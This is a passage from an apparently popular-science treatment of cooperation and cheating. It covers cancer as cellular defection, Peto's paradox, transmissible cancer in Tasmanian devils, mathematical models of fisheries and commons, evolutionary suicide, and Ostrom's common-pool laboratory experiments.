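| Division of labour | Cells mature into types with particular jobs | Cells stay immature and form a disorganised mass |
| Sharing of resources | Cells draw on a common supply of food and oxygen | A tumour makes new blood vessels grow towards it |
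| Upkeep of the surroundings | Cells maintain the protein framework around them, and the body clears their waste | Tumour cells break down the framework and invade nearby tissue |

Tumours often take too much from the body, by diverting its blood supply, and contribute too little, because their cells never mature. Some tumours in earthworms, for example, were full of blood vessels and destroyed the tissue around them. Aktipis and colleagues found failures in the division of labour in every form of multicellular life, including plants, fungi and seaweeds, although the standard list of cancer's hallmarks omits them.

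### The body's safeguards

Nearly every animal starts as a single fertilised egg, so its cells are genetically identical except for mutations that arise as they divide. A skin cell that stops dividing therefore loses very little genetically, because the body's eggs or sperm carry almost the same genes. Starting from one cell also stops most cheating cells from reaching the next generation, because a mutation in a lung cell, for example, dies with the body. If a mutation that destroys cooperation occurs in an egg, every cell of the new body inherits it, and the cheats have no cooperators to exploit.

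As the body develops, most of its cells lose the ability to divide freely. The main exceptions are stem cells, which replace worn-out tissue, and their immediate descendants. Several checks control each division, and a cell that starts to multiply too much may permanently stop dividing or kill itself.

Self-destruction, which involves genes such as *TP53*, also removes damaged cells. While *TP53* works, many mutations that might otherwise help a cell multiply will kill it instead. Laplane and colleagues explain that once mutations disable *TP53*, a cell can survive with severe genetic damage and pass it on. A mutation that would kill a cell with working *TP53* can therefore help a cell without it to multiply.

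The structure of a tissue can confine mutant cells that survive. The lining of the intestine consists of tiny pits called crypts, each with its own few stem cells. A fast-dividing mutant may take over its crypt, but it has no obvious way into the next one. Most cells in the lining that aren't stem cells leave the body within days, taking their mutations with them. The biologist John Cairns suggested in 1975 that this arrangement suppresses tumours.

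Confinement helps by limiting how many cells carry a first mutation and could acquire a second. Suppose a cancer needs two mutations in the same cell, and each occurs in one cell in a million. By chance alone, only one cell in a trillion would have both. But if the first mutation lets a cell produce a million descendants, one of them can be expected to have the second. If the crypt limits the mutant to ten descendants, the chance that any of them has the second mutation is about one in 100,000.

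This protection can fail because crypts themselves sometimes divide. Laplane and colleagues suggest that some growths in the colon form when whole crypts multiply out of control. Such a growth has far fewer competing units than a disorganised tumour of the same size, in which individual cells compete, so it should evolve more slowly. This may help explain why patients with well-organised tumours tend to do better.

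Finally, the immune system kills some abnormal cells, much as worker bees eat other workers' eggs. Tumours can evolve ways to avoid it, and some benefit from the inflammation it causes.

### Why the safeguards wear out and why they persist

Inside a body, a cell that escapes a safeguard can leave more descendants than its neighbours, so selection among cells favours losing safeguards. Selection among bodies favours keeping them, because a body that loses them is more likely to die before it reproduces. Cells can lose a safeguard within one lifetime, but the loss usually disappears when the body dies. Animals pass the genes for working safeguards to their young, so selection among bodies can preserve them across generations.

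A new safeguard against cancer can spread even if it benefits the body only slightly. Suppose cancer kills 1% of animals before they breed, and an inherited change cuts this to 0.5%. Animals with the change leave 0.995/0.990, or about 1.005, times as many offspring as the others. By the odds rule, a change that starts in one animal in 1,000 would reach half the population after about 1,370 generations.

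Preventing cancer after an animal has finished breeding affects how many offspring it leaves much less than preventing it earlier. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, argues that bodies suppress cheating by cells just strongly and long enough to reach reproductive age and function well until then. In humans, selection can act later in life, because parents and grandparents help children survive. Many people also develop cancer early. Laplane and colleagues report that between 2017 and 2019, 5.9% of women and 3.5% of men in the United States developed cancer before they were 50.

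Better protection can also have disadvantages. Wounds heal partly because cells divide and new blood vessels grow, and cancers often use the same processes. Some evidence links inherited *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* mutations, which raise cancer risk, to greater fertility. If predators kill most members of a species young, few live long enough to benefit from extra protection against cancer.

Mutant cells can spread without harming the body. Cells with mutations in the *NOTCH1* gene often spread through the lining of the oesophagus, but they may protect against cancer there. Some non-cancerous mutant cells can even displace cancerous ones.

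### Peto's paradox

In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto argued that cancer rates differ far less between species than cell numbers and lifespans would suggest. This is known as Peto's paradox, because if any cell can start a cancer, larger and longer-lived animals should get much more of it. Size does matter within a species. Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that taller people get more cancer than shorter ones.

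His example compared humans with mice. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells and lives about 30 times as long. Suppose cancer requires m mutations in one cell, and that each occurs at the same slow, steady rate in both species. For an animal with N cells and a lifespan of t, the risk is then roughly proportional to

N × tᵐ

as long as the risk remains small. With one mutation, a human's predicted risk is 30,000 times a mouse's. With two, it is 900,000 times. Mice often get cancer, so if the prediction were right, few people would reach adulthood without it.

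The recent debate is about a much smaller difference. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed post-mortem records for 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Malignant tumours, which invade other tissue, were somewhat more common in larger species, and the researchers concluded that the paradox does not exist.

But as *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) and *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) both point out, a modest increase does not explain why a huge one is missing. Butler and colleagues' own results also suggest that large animals have better defences. Birds and mammals with a history of rapid changes in body size had less cancer than their present size would predict. By this estimate, an Asian elephant has the cancer risk expected of an animal a tenth of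 its size. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, which may be part of the reason.

Compton and colleagues doubt this use of evolutionary history because it counts rapid decreases in body size as well as rapid increases. A small species descended from a large one might have inherited its ancestor's defences.

Other large datasets give conflicting results on the effect of body size. In *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, which covers 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species, tumours are more common in species with heavier adults. But *Peto's paradox revisited* describes a study of more than 100,000 zoo animals from 191 species in which cancer was unrelated to body size or adult life expectancy.

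In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025), Dujon, Biro and colleagues reanalysed several of the datasets. In one mammal dataset, malignant tumours became slightly more common as body size increased, while in another, deaths from cancer became slightly less common. Large animals may be able to survive bigger tumours, or zoos may give them better care. The data are also noisy. If 10% of a species has cancer, examining 20 dead animals would find no cases about 12% of the time. Two studies of Asian elephants put the share with malignant tumours at 0.4% and 14.6%.

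Dujon and colleagues therefore consider the paradox unresolved, but they expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict. One reason may be that longer-lived mammals acquire mutations more slowly. Size is a poor guide to a particular species' risk. In *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, 63% of ferrets had tumours, compared with fewer than 1.3% of common porpoises, which are much larger.

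### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A cancer can outlive its host only if living cancer cells enter another animal and survive there. Most cancers have no route between bodies, and an immune system normally destroys tissue from another animal. According to *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)*, biologists had documented transmissible cancers in only 11 species by 2025: dogs, Tasmanian devils and nine invertebrate species.

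Tasmanian devils, marsupials that live on the Australian island of Tasmania, can catch cancer from one another. They often bite each other while feeding on a carcass or during the breeding season, and the bites can transfer tumour cells. A photographer documented the first cases in 1996 (Australian Geographic, 2026). *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cancer began in a single female, probably between 1982 and 1991. It is nearly always fatal and has spread through most of the devils' range.

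The tumour may escape attack by reducing the cell-surface molecules that help the immune system recognise foreign tissue. But a second devil cancer, DFT2, still makes one of the proteins needed for those molecules, so this may not be the whole explanation.

Mathis (2026), in *Saving Our Darling Devils*, reports that the devil population fell from about 53,000 to 15,000. Across nine infected sites, local populations shrank by an average of 77%. The cancer therefore uses up the supply of new bodies as well as killing the one it lives in, like the viruses that exhausted their bacteria.

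### Can the devils survive?

Whether the cancer could wipe out the devils depends partly on how often they bite one another when few remain. Suppose each sick devil infects three others at the original population density. If bites fall in proportion to density, each sick devil infects only one other when a third of the population is left, and the cancer dwindles if numbers drop further. But if devils still seek out mates and bite just as often, each sick devil still infects three others even when few remain. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an early analysis of the disease, warned that a cancer spreading this way could drive its only host extinct.

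Later research found evidence of both patterns, and devils still live throughout their range. The disease develops slowly, so infected females can often breed again before they die, and mothers do not appear to pass it to their young. Very sick devils have less contact with others. After a population declines, females also use smaller areas that overlap less, which reduces the chance of infection.

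The devils may also be evolving resistance. Some tumours have disappeared without treatment, and researchers have linked this to genetic differences in both the devils and the tumours. In one analysis, the combination of a devil's genes and a tumour's genes explained about 32% of the variation in how quickly devils became infected. The devils' genes alone explained 12%, and the tumours' genes alone 8%.

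Storfer and colleagues describe two computer models that followed the devils for 50 generations, or about 100 years. In the earlier model, the cancer died out in 57% of runs, the devils died out in 21%, and both survived in 22%. In the later model, which included evolution in both the devils and the cancer, the devils had a 77% chance of survival, and both survived in 50% of runs. If the 77% includes the runs where both survived, it is close to the devils' 79% survival rate in the earlier model. The larger difference is that the cancer was more likely to survive in the later model. When it did, devil numbers recovered to about 60% of their original level.

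Researchers disagree about whether the epidemic has levelled off. A 2020 study by Patton and colleagues used tumour genomes to estimate that each infected devil was infecting only about one other, down from a peak of about 3.5. Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024), in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, found serious errors in that study. The mutation rate estimated in the 2020 study was about 1,300 times theirs. They also argued that neither group's samples were suitable for measuring transmission, because both groups had chosen tumours to represent different places, times and lineages.

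Storfer and colleagues accept that the mutation rate was too high, but say that reanalysing both groups' data still shows transmission falling to about one new case per infected devil. Correcting the mutation rate does not solve the sampling problem, so the tumour genomes are weak evidence that the epidemic has stabilised. The devils' continued presence in the wild is better evidence for their survival. Stammnitz and colleagues agree that the decline has slowed, but consider the outlook uncertain.

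DFT2, identified in 2014, could still change that outlook. In the lab it grew twice as fast as the first cancer but reached a lower maximum density, much like the fast but wasteful types that win shared resources. It displaced the first cancer whenever researchers grew the two together. So far it has been less destructive in the wild. The University of Tasmania's *Tasmanian devils showing signs of coexistence with second cancer* reports that, over more than a decade of monitoring, DFT2 has spread more slowly than researchers expected and affected populations have remained stable.

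Adding healthy devils from elsewhere may not help the wild population, because it could make infected areas more crowded and dilute any resistance that has evolved there. Storfer and colleagues consider a vaccine the most promising intervention, but it is not yet clear whether one will work.

### How far the comparison with cancer holds

A tumour often kills by damaging an organ, without exhausting the body's food or oxygen. It can block an airway or press on the brain while most of the body's cells remain healthy, so where cheating cells grow can matter more than what share of the body they make up. Tasmanian devils' tumours, for example, can grow around the mouth and stop the animals from eating (Colossal Foundation, 2026). A herd that eats all the grass exhausts a resource instead, but in both cases members of a population multiply until they destroy something they depend on. Laplane and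 colleagues' account of cancer-like processes covers both, because it requires only that uncontrolled reproduction at one level destroys the larger unit.

Ordinary cancers also have to start afresh in every body, so a tumour has at most one lifetime to evolve ways around the body's defences. Its adaptations usually die with its host. For this reason, Laplane and colleagues do not count ordinary cancer as multilevel selection in the strict sense used by the geneticist George Price, which requires the results of selection at both levels to pass to the next generation. Selection still acts on cells and on bodies, but mostly separately. Transmissible cancers are an exception because their adaptations can outlast a host.

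Although cancer cells defect against the body, they often cooperate with one another. In *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) describe a mouse model of lung cancer in which two types of tumour cell spread to other organs only when they were together. In a breast cancer model, one group of cells depended on a growth signal that another group released.

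Laplane and colleagues suggest that selection among groups of cells could favour this cooperation. New tumours elsewhere in the body usually start from clusters of cells, and clusters whose cells work well together may be more likely to survive the journey. The cells in a cluster can also be close relatives. But tumours may not spread through enough generations within one body for such selection to have much effect. Another possibility, raised by Capp and colleagues, is that cancer cells can reuse genes for cooperation that they inherited from healthy cells, so a tumour need not evolve every form of cooperation from scratch.

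When tumour cells cooperate, some can cheat. Some tumour cells release substances that make blood vessels grow, and others can use the vessels without helping to grow them. If the second kind spreads too far, the tumour may lose its blood supply and shrink or die. Dujon and colleagues mention such "hypertumours", which grow at the expense of other tumours, as one possible reason that malignant tumours may do less well in large animals.

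## Harvesters and a regrowing resource: when models predict collapse

A tumour can kill long before the body runs out of food, but in a fishery or a forest the usual danger is that the resource runs out. Whether it does depends on how fast it grows back as well as on how many users defect. A resource that grows back quickly can survive even if every user defects. Punishing defectors will not save a resource that grows back so slowly that it can disappear even when everyone follows the rules.

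### Regrowth against harvest

Take a stock of fish, and let n be its size as a share of the carrying capacity, so that n = 1 means a full sea. Boats catch fish in proportion to how many there are, because scarce fish are harder to find. The stock then changes at the rate

dn/dt = rn(1 − n) − hn

where r is the yearly growth rate of a sparse stock and h is the harvest rate, also per year. Li and colleagues treat this as the baseline model of fishery economics. The stock stops changing when

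n = 1 − h/r

If h is as large as r or larger, the stock shrinks to nothing.

Suppose the whole fleet harvests at a rate of 0.06 when everyone cooperates and 0.12 when everyone defects. The stock settles at these shares of capacity:

| Regrowth rate r | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 70% | 40% |

The middle row is the only one where the fleet's behaviour decides whether the fish survive. In that row, a mixed fleet leaves some fish as long as more than a third of its members cooperate. The remaining stock may be small, since a fleet that is half cooperators holds it at 10% of capacity. The stock can fall to zero, whereas the simulated land at Aksum never lost its natural fertility.

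Cooperation still slows the decline in the top row. Once the fish are scarce, cooperators reduce the stock by about 1% a year, which halves it every 69 years, while defectors would halve it every 10 years.

A harvest rate that is sensible for one stock can ruin another. Li and colleagues show that the largest sustainable catch comes from keeping a stock at half its capacity, which means harvesting at half its regrowth rate, r. When r is 0.20, the best harvest rate is 0.10, and defectors get a slightly larger yearly catch than cooperators would (0.048 of capacity against 0.042). When r is 0.10, the best rate is 0.05, so even cooperators overfish slightly.

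Fishing also costs money. In the same model, boats keep joining an unregulated fishery until the catch barely covers the cost of fishing, and some fish survive because the last ones cost too much to find. High fish prices or low fishing costs weaken this protection. An owner with no rivals may also choose to wipe out a stock if the money from selling the fish would grow faster in another investment than the fish grow in the sea.

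### Why punishment cannot rescue a slow resource

Sarkar (2023), in *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, added inspections and fines to a model of this kind. Cooperators take a permitted catch that rises with the stock, and defectors take 70% more. An inspector catches a defector with probability p and imposes a fine β. Harvesters gradually shift to whichever strategy pays better, so cooperation spreads when the average fine, pβ, exceeds the value of the extra catch. With Sarkar's settings, the condition is

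pβ > 0.35n

Defectors' extra catch is worth more when fish are plentiful, so a fine that deters them when the stock is low may be too small when it is high.

In these simulations, a population of cooperators harvests at a rate of 0.5 and a population of defectors at 0.85. The equations give the stocks below if we ignore the few fish that natural predators eat.

| Regrowth rate | Average fine pβ | Harvesters | Stock |
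|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | All cooperate | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | Cooperation rises and falls | Rises and falls |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 47% cooperate | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | All cooperate | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | All defect | 15% |
| 1.0 | 0.125 | 59% cooperate | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | All cooperate | 50% |

At a regrowth rate of 0.3, the fine led everyone to cooperate, but the fish still vanished. Punishment can turn defectors into cooperators, but only a smaller permitted catch can bring the harvest below what cooperators already take. In the fishery with a regrowth rate of 0.05, cutting the cooperators' harvest rate from 0.06 to 0.04 would let the stock settle at 20% of capacity.

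Where the resource can survive, the size of the fine matters a great deal. When both types persist, the stock settles at the level where the fine exactly cancels defectors' extra catch, whatever the regrowth rate. An average fine of 0.05 therefore leaves almost the same stock at regrowth rates of 0.8 and 1.0, because the faster regrowth supports more defectors instead of a larger stock.

Harvesters give up nothing for inspections in this model, and it does not explain how anyone willing to punish would survive in competition with those who are not.

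### Incentives that change with the resource

Scarcity can change people's behaviour without an inspector. The best-known model of this appears in Weitz, Eksin and colleagues' *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (2016). It has two equations, one for the users and one for the resource:

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)[f_C − f_D]

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

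x is the share of cooperators, and n is the state of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector. A small ε means behaviour changes quickly compared with the resource. θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource, relative to the rate at which defectors degrade it.

The upper equation is the replicator dynamics, so cooperators gain share whenever they earn more than defectors. In the lower one, the resource improves when cooperators make up more than 1/(1 + θ) of the population. If θ is 2, that threshold is a third, the same as in the fishery with a regrowth rate of 0.10. The thresholds match because, when fish are scarce, a fleet of only cooperators lets the stock grow at a rate of 0.04 and a fleet of only defectors shrinks it at 0.02, a ratio of 2.

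The payoffs come from meetings between pairs of users. A cooperator earns R if it meets another cooperator and S if it meets a defector. A defector earns T from meeting a cooperator and P from meeting another defector. Therefore

f_C = xR + (1 − x)S

f_D = xT + (1 − x)P

Each of the four payoffs has one value when the resource is depleted (R₀, for example) and another when it is full (R₁). In between, the payoff is a weighted average of the two, such as R = (1 − n)R₀ + nR₁.

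What happens in the long run depends on four differences between payoffs. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, interpret them as incentives to lead or follow a change in behaviour:

| Incentive | Definition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | S₀ − P₀ | Cooperating among defectors when the resource is depleted |
| F₀ | R₀ − T₀ | Cooperating among cooperators when the resource is depleted |
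| L₁ | T₁ − R₁ | Defecting among cooperators when the resource is full |
| F₁ | P₁ − S₁ | Defecting among defectors when the resource is full |

L₁ is the reward for starting a gold rush, and F₁ is the reward for joining one. L₀ and F₀ are the rewards for starting and joining an effort to save the resource. Weitz and colleagues assume that defecting always pays when the resource is full, so L₁ and F₁ are positive. There are then three main outcomes:

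- The resource settles at a steady level if L₀ > 0, F₀ > −θL₀ and F₀F₁ < L₀L₁.
- The resource swings between depletion and plenty forever if L₀ > 0 and F₀F₁ > L₀L₁.
- The resource collapses if L₀ ≤ 0, or if F₀ < −θL₀.

In one of their examples, L₀ is 0.25, F₀ is 1.5, L₁ is 0.5 and F₁ is 0.25. The resource swings because F₀F₁, at 0.375, is greater than L₀L₁, at 0.125. If F₀ were 0.4 instead, F₀F₁ would be 0.1, which is less than L₀L₁, and the resource would settle. With θ at 2, it would settle at 47% full, with a third of the users cooperating.

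The swings happen because large rewards for followers push behaviour too far in each direction. When the resource is nearly depleted, harvesters do better by cooperating, and the benefit grows as others cooperate, so nearly everyone soon cooperates and the resource recovers. Harvesters then do better by defecting, and that benefit also grows as others defect, so nearly everyone defects and the resource runs down. Each swing lasts longer than the one before and comes closer to the extremes. In the equations, the resource never reaches exactly zero, but a real fish stock could lose its last breeding pair at a low point.

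### Why cooperation must pay when the resource is scarce

A resource can recover only if cooperators become common enough to restore it. When defectors have nearly exhausted it, cooperators are rare and meet defectors almost every time, so even a large reward for cooperating with other cooperators barely helps them. They can increase only if cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting when everyone else defects, which is what L₀ > 0 means.

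The yeast that live on table sugar meet this requirement because cooperators keep a little of the sugar they release, but the bacteria that live on gelatin do not meet it.

In Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz says that "idealism matters" because a small group of cooperators can in time improve conditions for everyone. In his model, this happens only when the few cooperators earn more than the defectors around them. If they earn less, they dwindle and the resource collapses.

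Outside intervention can also fail to prevent collapse. In *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues (2018) used a computer to search for the best way to adjust R₀, the payoff for cooperating with another cooperator when the resource is depleted. In the cases they tried where the resource would otherwise have collapsed, none of the schedules the search found prevented depletion. In a case where the resource would have settled by itself, the best schedule made it swing. This is partly because they scored schedules by adding up n² over time, so a resource that is full half the time and empty half the time scores 0.5, while one that is always half full scores 0.25.

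People in the model also responded to their beliefs about the resource, and those beliefs lagged behind its true state. The delay made the swings larger, because people kept defecting after the resource had begun to fail and kept cooperating after it had recovered. In one simulation, a delay caused swings in a resource that would otherwise have settled.

In Weitz and colleagues' model, the resource changes only because of what its users do. Tilman and colleagues studied resources that also regrow or decay on their own, and found that cycles then occur only if the resource changes slowly compared with behaviour. Their simplest fishery model never cycles. Heavy fishing pays more than light fishing when fish are plentiful enough to cover the cost of the extra effort, and less when they are not. Fishers gain nothing extra by doing what others do, so the fleet settles into a stable mixture of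 heavy and light fishing. Cycles can occur if fishers learn from one another and a method becomes more efficient as it becomes more common.

These results apply only to harvest rates that the fish can survive. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) describes later models that add mutation, groups of more than two, and resources that differ from place to place.

### When several populations share one resource

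Countries that fish the same sea may have different rules. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) extends the model to one "responsible" population, whose incentives would sustain the resource if it were alone, and any number of "greedy" ones, whose members always do better by defecting. The resource collapses if the greedy populations together degrade it faster than the responsible population restores it when all its members cooperate.

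If G is below θ, the resource can hold steady, but only when the share of the responsible population that cooperates is

x = (α + G)/(α + θ)

where α is the rate at which that population would degrade the resource if all its members defected. Suppose α is 0.4 and θ is 1. Without greedy neighbours, 29% of the responsible population must cooperate. If G is 0.5, the figure is 64%, and as G approaches 1 it approaches 100%. The resource can therefore collapse even when G is below θ, if the rewards for cooperating are too weak to keep that many people doing it.

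Vahmian and Paarporn then let each greedy population have a leader who chooses how much to extract. A leader's payoff is that amount multiplied by the level of the resource, so taking too much is self-defeating. One might expect a growing number of such leaders to destroy the resource. But if each leader stays within what the resource can bear, given what the others take, it can survive any number of them. It does so when F₀ is positive, meaning that cooperators in the responsible population still do better than defectors when the resource is depleted and everyone around them cooperates. As the number of greedy populations grows, the resource approaches the level

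F₀/(F₀ + L₁)

With L₁ at 2.1, as in their simulations, the resource ends up 28% full if F₀ is 0.8 and 9% full if F₀ is 0.2. If F₀ is zero or negative, the resource falls to zero. Each greedy population's payoff shrinks towards zero in every case.

The resource's survival is precarious, because total extraction ends up at θ and anything more destroys it. At exactly θ, the resource could settle at more than one level, including zero, and Vahmian and Paarporn assume it settles at the highest. They also assume that every leader can see what the others are taking. The model has other stable outcomes in which the resource is gone. If the other leaders together already take more than θ, a leader can't save the resource by holding back, and so has no reason to.

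Paarporn and Nelson's *Two competing populations with a common environmental resource* (2024), an earlier version with a single greedy population, compared two ways of rewarding restraint in the responsible population. Rewarding people for cooperating alongside other cooperators protected the resource much more than rewarding them for cooperating among defectors. Cooperation must still be the better choice among defectors, but the responsible population already met that requirement. It also needs a large share of cooperators to offset its neighbour, and once it has them, a reward for cooperating alongside them applies to most encounters.

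### More harvesters, less time to respond

So far the number of harvesters has been fixed. If it grows, the total harvest can exceed what the resource can sustain, even when everyone cooperates. Suppose each additional harvester adds equally to the harvest rate. A population harvesting at half the rate the stock can survive is one doubling away from the limit. That leaves people 20 years to notice the problem and agree on what to do if the population doubles every 20 years, but only a day if it doubles daily. Starting with fewer harvesters helps little, since halving the initial number delays reaching the limit by only one doubling time.

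Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource*, let the number of harvesters, N, change along with their behaviour and the resource. Scaled so that a full resource is 1, their equations are

dN/dt = N × average payoff

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

dn/dt = rn(1 − n) − n[e_C x + e_D(1 − x)]

where e_C and e_D are the harvest rates of a population made up only of cooperators or only of defectors. Payoffs fall as the harvesters become crowded. The regrowth rate sets the same limits as in the simple fishery: the resource always collapses if r is below e_C and always survives if r is above e_D. Between the two, the same incentives can lead to collapse from some starting points and to full recovery from others.

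The third equation does not contain N, so a thousand harvesters would take no larger a share of the stock than ten. Harvesters survive the resource's collapse because they have another source of support in the model. The model therefore shows how population growth affects the spread of defection, but leaves out the extra demand from more harvesters.

An earlier model by the same group, Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues' *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (2021), makes the problem of timing clearer. Every payoff there is multiplied by 1 − N/K, where K is the largest number of harvesters that the surroundings can support. As the population fills up, growth and changes in behaviour slow down together. If cooperators lead defectors by a constant fraction s of the average payoff, their odds change by the factor

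(final population / starting population)ˢ

Suppose the population grows from 100 to 10,000 and cooperators have a 10% lead the whole time. Their odds rise by a factor of 100^0.1, or 1.58, which would take them from 20% of the population to 28%. Faster growth would not increase that change, because it depends on the number of doublings, which is fewer than seven here.

If the harvesters double every year, they will be close to their population limit in less than a decade, while a resource that takes several decades to run down will still look plentiful. Defecting will have been the better strategy during nearly all of that growth. By the time scarcity makes cooperation worthwhile, the mix of cooperators and defectors has almost stopped changing, and the resource collapses if cooperators make up less than 1/(1 + θ) of the population. If the harvesters multiplied more slowly, scarcity would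 have time to favour cooperators before the population reached its limit.

The same freeze can protect a resource. If nearly everyone cooperates at the start, the population may fill up before defectors can spread, even when an individual always gains more by defecting.

Behaviour probably wouldn't freeze like this in a real population. When a habitat is full, births still replace deaths, so one type can keep displacing another. The 2022 model allows for this by letting death rates differ, and the outcome then depends partly on which type can sustain larger numbers in a crowd. Das Bairagya and colleagues proposed experiments with microbes to test whether starting conditions matter as much as both models predict. Researchers could start cultures with the same mixture of cooperators and defectors at different densities, and measure whether the sparser ones end differently.

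### How selection can drive a population extinct

Harvesters with no other source of food would die out with their resource. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a trait spreads because it benefits its carriers, and its spread drives the population extinct. Whether this is possible often depends on whether the population declines gradually or collapses suddenly.

Suppose the harvesters in the earlier fishery, where the regrowth rate is 0.10, live only on its fish and pass their greed on to their offspring. If the catch falls in proportion to the stock, the stock eventually reaches a low level, perhaps 10% of capacity, at which extra fishing uses as much energy as the extra fish provide. Greedier harvesters then have no advantage, and the decline stops with few fish and few harvesters left.

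Now suppose that the fish gather in shoals and remain easy to catch when few are left. The total catch, H, no longer falls with the stock:

dn/dt = rn(1 − n) − H

The stock regrows fastest at half its capacity, where it adds r/4, or 0.025, a year. As greedier harvesters spread, H creeps upwards:

| Total yearly catch H | Where the stock settles | Smallest stock that can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 80% | 20% |
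| 0.024 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.026 | Nowhere: it collapses | None |

Just before the collapse, the fish stock is still at half of capacity, and fishers still gain by taking more. The start of the collapse is also hard to notice. At a catch of 0.026, the stock takes about 79 years to fall from 50% to 40% of capacity, then only about 59 more to disappear. Fishers could stop the collapse by catching less, but once the stock is down to 40%, they would have to cut the catch below 0.024.

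Gradual decline protects other kinds of population for a similar reason. Traits that help individuals exploit their neighbours bring little benefit once few neighbours are left. Selection then favours traits that improve growth at low density, which moves the population away from extinction. When a population collapses suddenly at a threshold, it is still crowded just before the collapse, so the harmful trait keeps its advantage until no stable population is left.

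Sudden thresholds are common where individuals need one another. A population has a strong Allee effect if it cannot replace itself below a certain size, for example because its members cannot find mates. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that choose where to breed, such as flies laying eggs in apples. Each animal can settle at a site or keep looking, depending on how many others are already there. Selection usually made the population steadier and spread the animals more evenly. Occasionally it drove them extinct, which could happen when the population reached the smallest size from which it could recover.

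Microbes that digest their food with shared enzymes are another likely case. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil bacteria. At an isolated site, mutants that make less enzyme always have the advantage, as defectors did in the chemostat, and enzyme production declines until the population dies out. In small populations, a mutant that makes more enzyme may take over by chance and interrupt this decline.

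A gradual decline does not always prevent collapse when other species are present. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a model of a predator that also competes with its prey for food. As the predator evolves a broader diet, it passes a point where the prey species can invade. Nothing changes abruptly at that point, but once some prey arrive, the community shifts and the predator dies out.

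The same paper notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many kinds of ecological model, but researchers who work with real organisms have rarely studied it. The cheating strains of *Myxococcus* that crashed their own laboratory populations are among the few examples. In the wild, a researcher would have to show that the trait spread because it benefited its carriers and that its spread, not a drought or disease, killed the population. The role of a sudden threshold would be easier to test in the laboratory. Researchers could grow the same defectors in two settings, one where sparse populations can still grow and one where they cannot, and see whether populations die out only in the second.

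## People sharing a resource: punishment in experiments and communities

In the fishery models, an inspector fined defectors at no expense to the fishers. Many real communities have no inspector, so anyone who wants to punish overuse has to spend time or money on it. In laboratory experiments, many people do pay to punish others, but the fees they pay and the fines they impose often use up whatever the group gains. Punishment works much better when the group can also talk. In some cities, though, people punished generous members as well as free-riders, and punishment did little to raise contributions.

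### A common pool in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people can keep an agreement about a shared resource when nobody outside the group enforces it. In the game, which Ostrom (2005) later described in detail, eight players each received either 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between two investments. One paid a fixed 5 cents per token. The other worked like a fishing ground, where each extra boat leaves less for the rest.

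If the group puts X tokens into the common pool, a player who has e tokens and puts in x of them earns, in cents,

5(e − x) + x(23 − 0.25X)

Each token in the pool returns 23 − 0.25X cents, where X is the number of tokens in the pool, so adding a token lowers the return on every other token by a quarter of a cent.

The group earns most when the pool holds 36 tokens, each returning 14 cents. But a player who then moves one more token into the pool gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven lose a total of about 7.9 cents. If every player considers only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the return per token drops to 7 cents. At 72 tokens, the pool pays no better than the factory job.

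The results below show how much of the largest possible gain over the factory wage each kind of group achieved. A negative figure means the players would have earned more by ignoring the pool.

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose alone, without talking | 10 | 37% |
| Choose alone, without talking | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Almost 100% |
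| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 25 | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85% |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | 25 | 93% |

Players with more tokens could do more damage. Eight players with 10 tokens each could put at most 80 into the pool, but with 25 each they could put in 200, and every token would then lose 27 cents. Many players followed a rule of thumb, putting in more if the pool had just paid over 5 cents a token and less if it had paid under 5. Their investments rose until the return fell sharply, then dropped, then rose again. Peter Deadman's simulated players followed similar rules and produced the same swings, so overuse did not depend on careful selfish calculation.

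Players who talked mostly kept their agreements, although standard game theory predicts that talking will change nothing, because anyone can break a promise when they return to their own screen. Players with 10 tokens exceeded the agreed amount on only 19 of 368 occasions (5%), and those with 25 tokens did so 13% of the time. They could see only the group's total, so they scolded the culprit without knowing who it was. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the culprit comply again.

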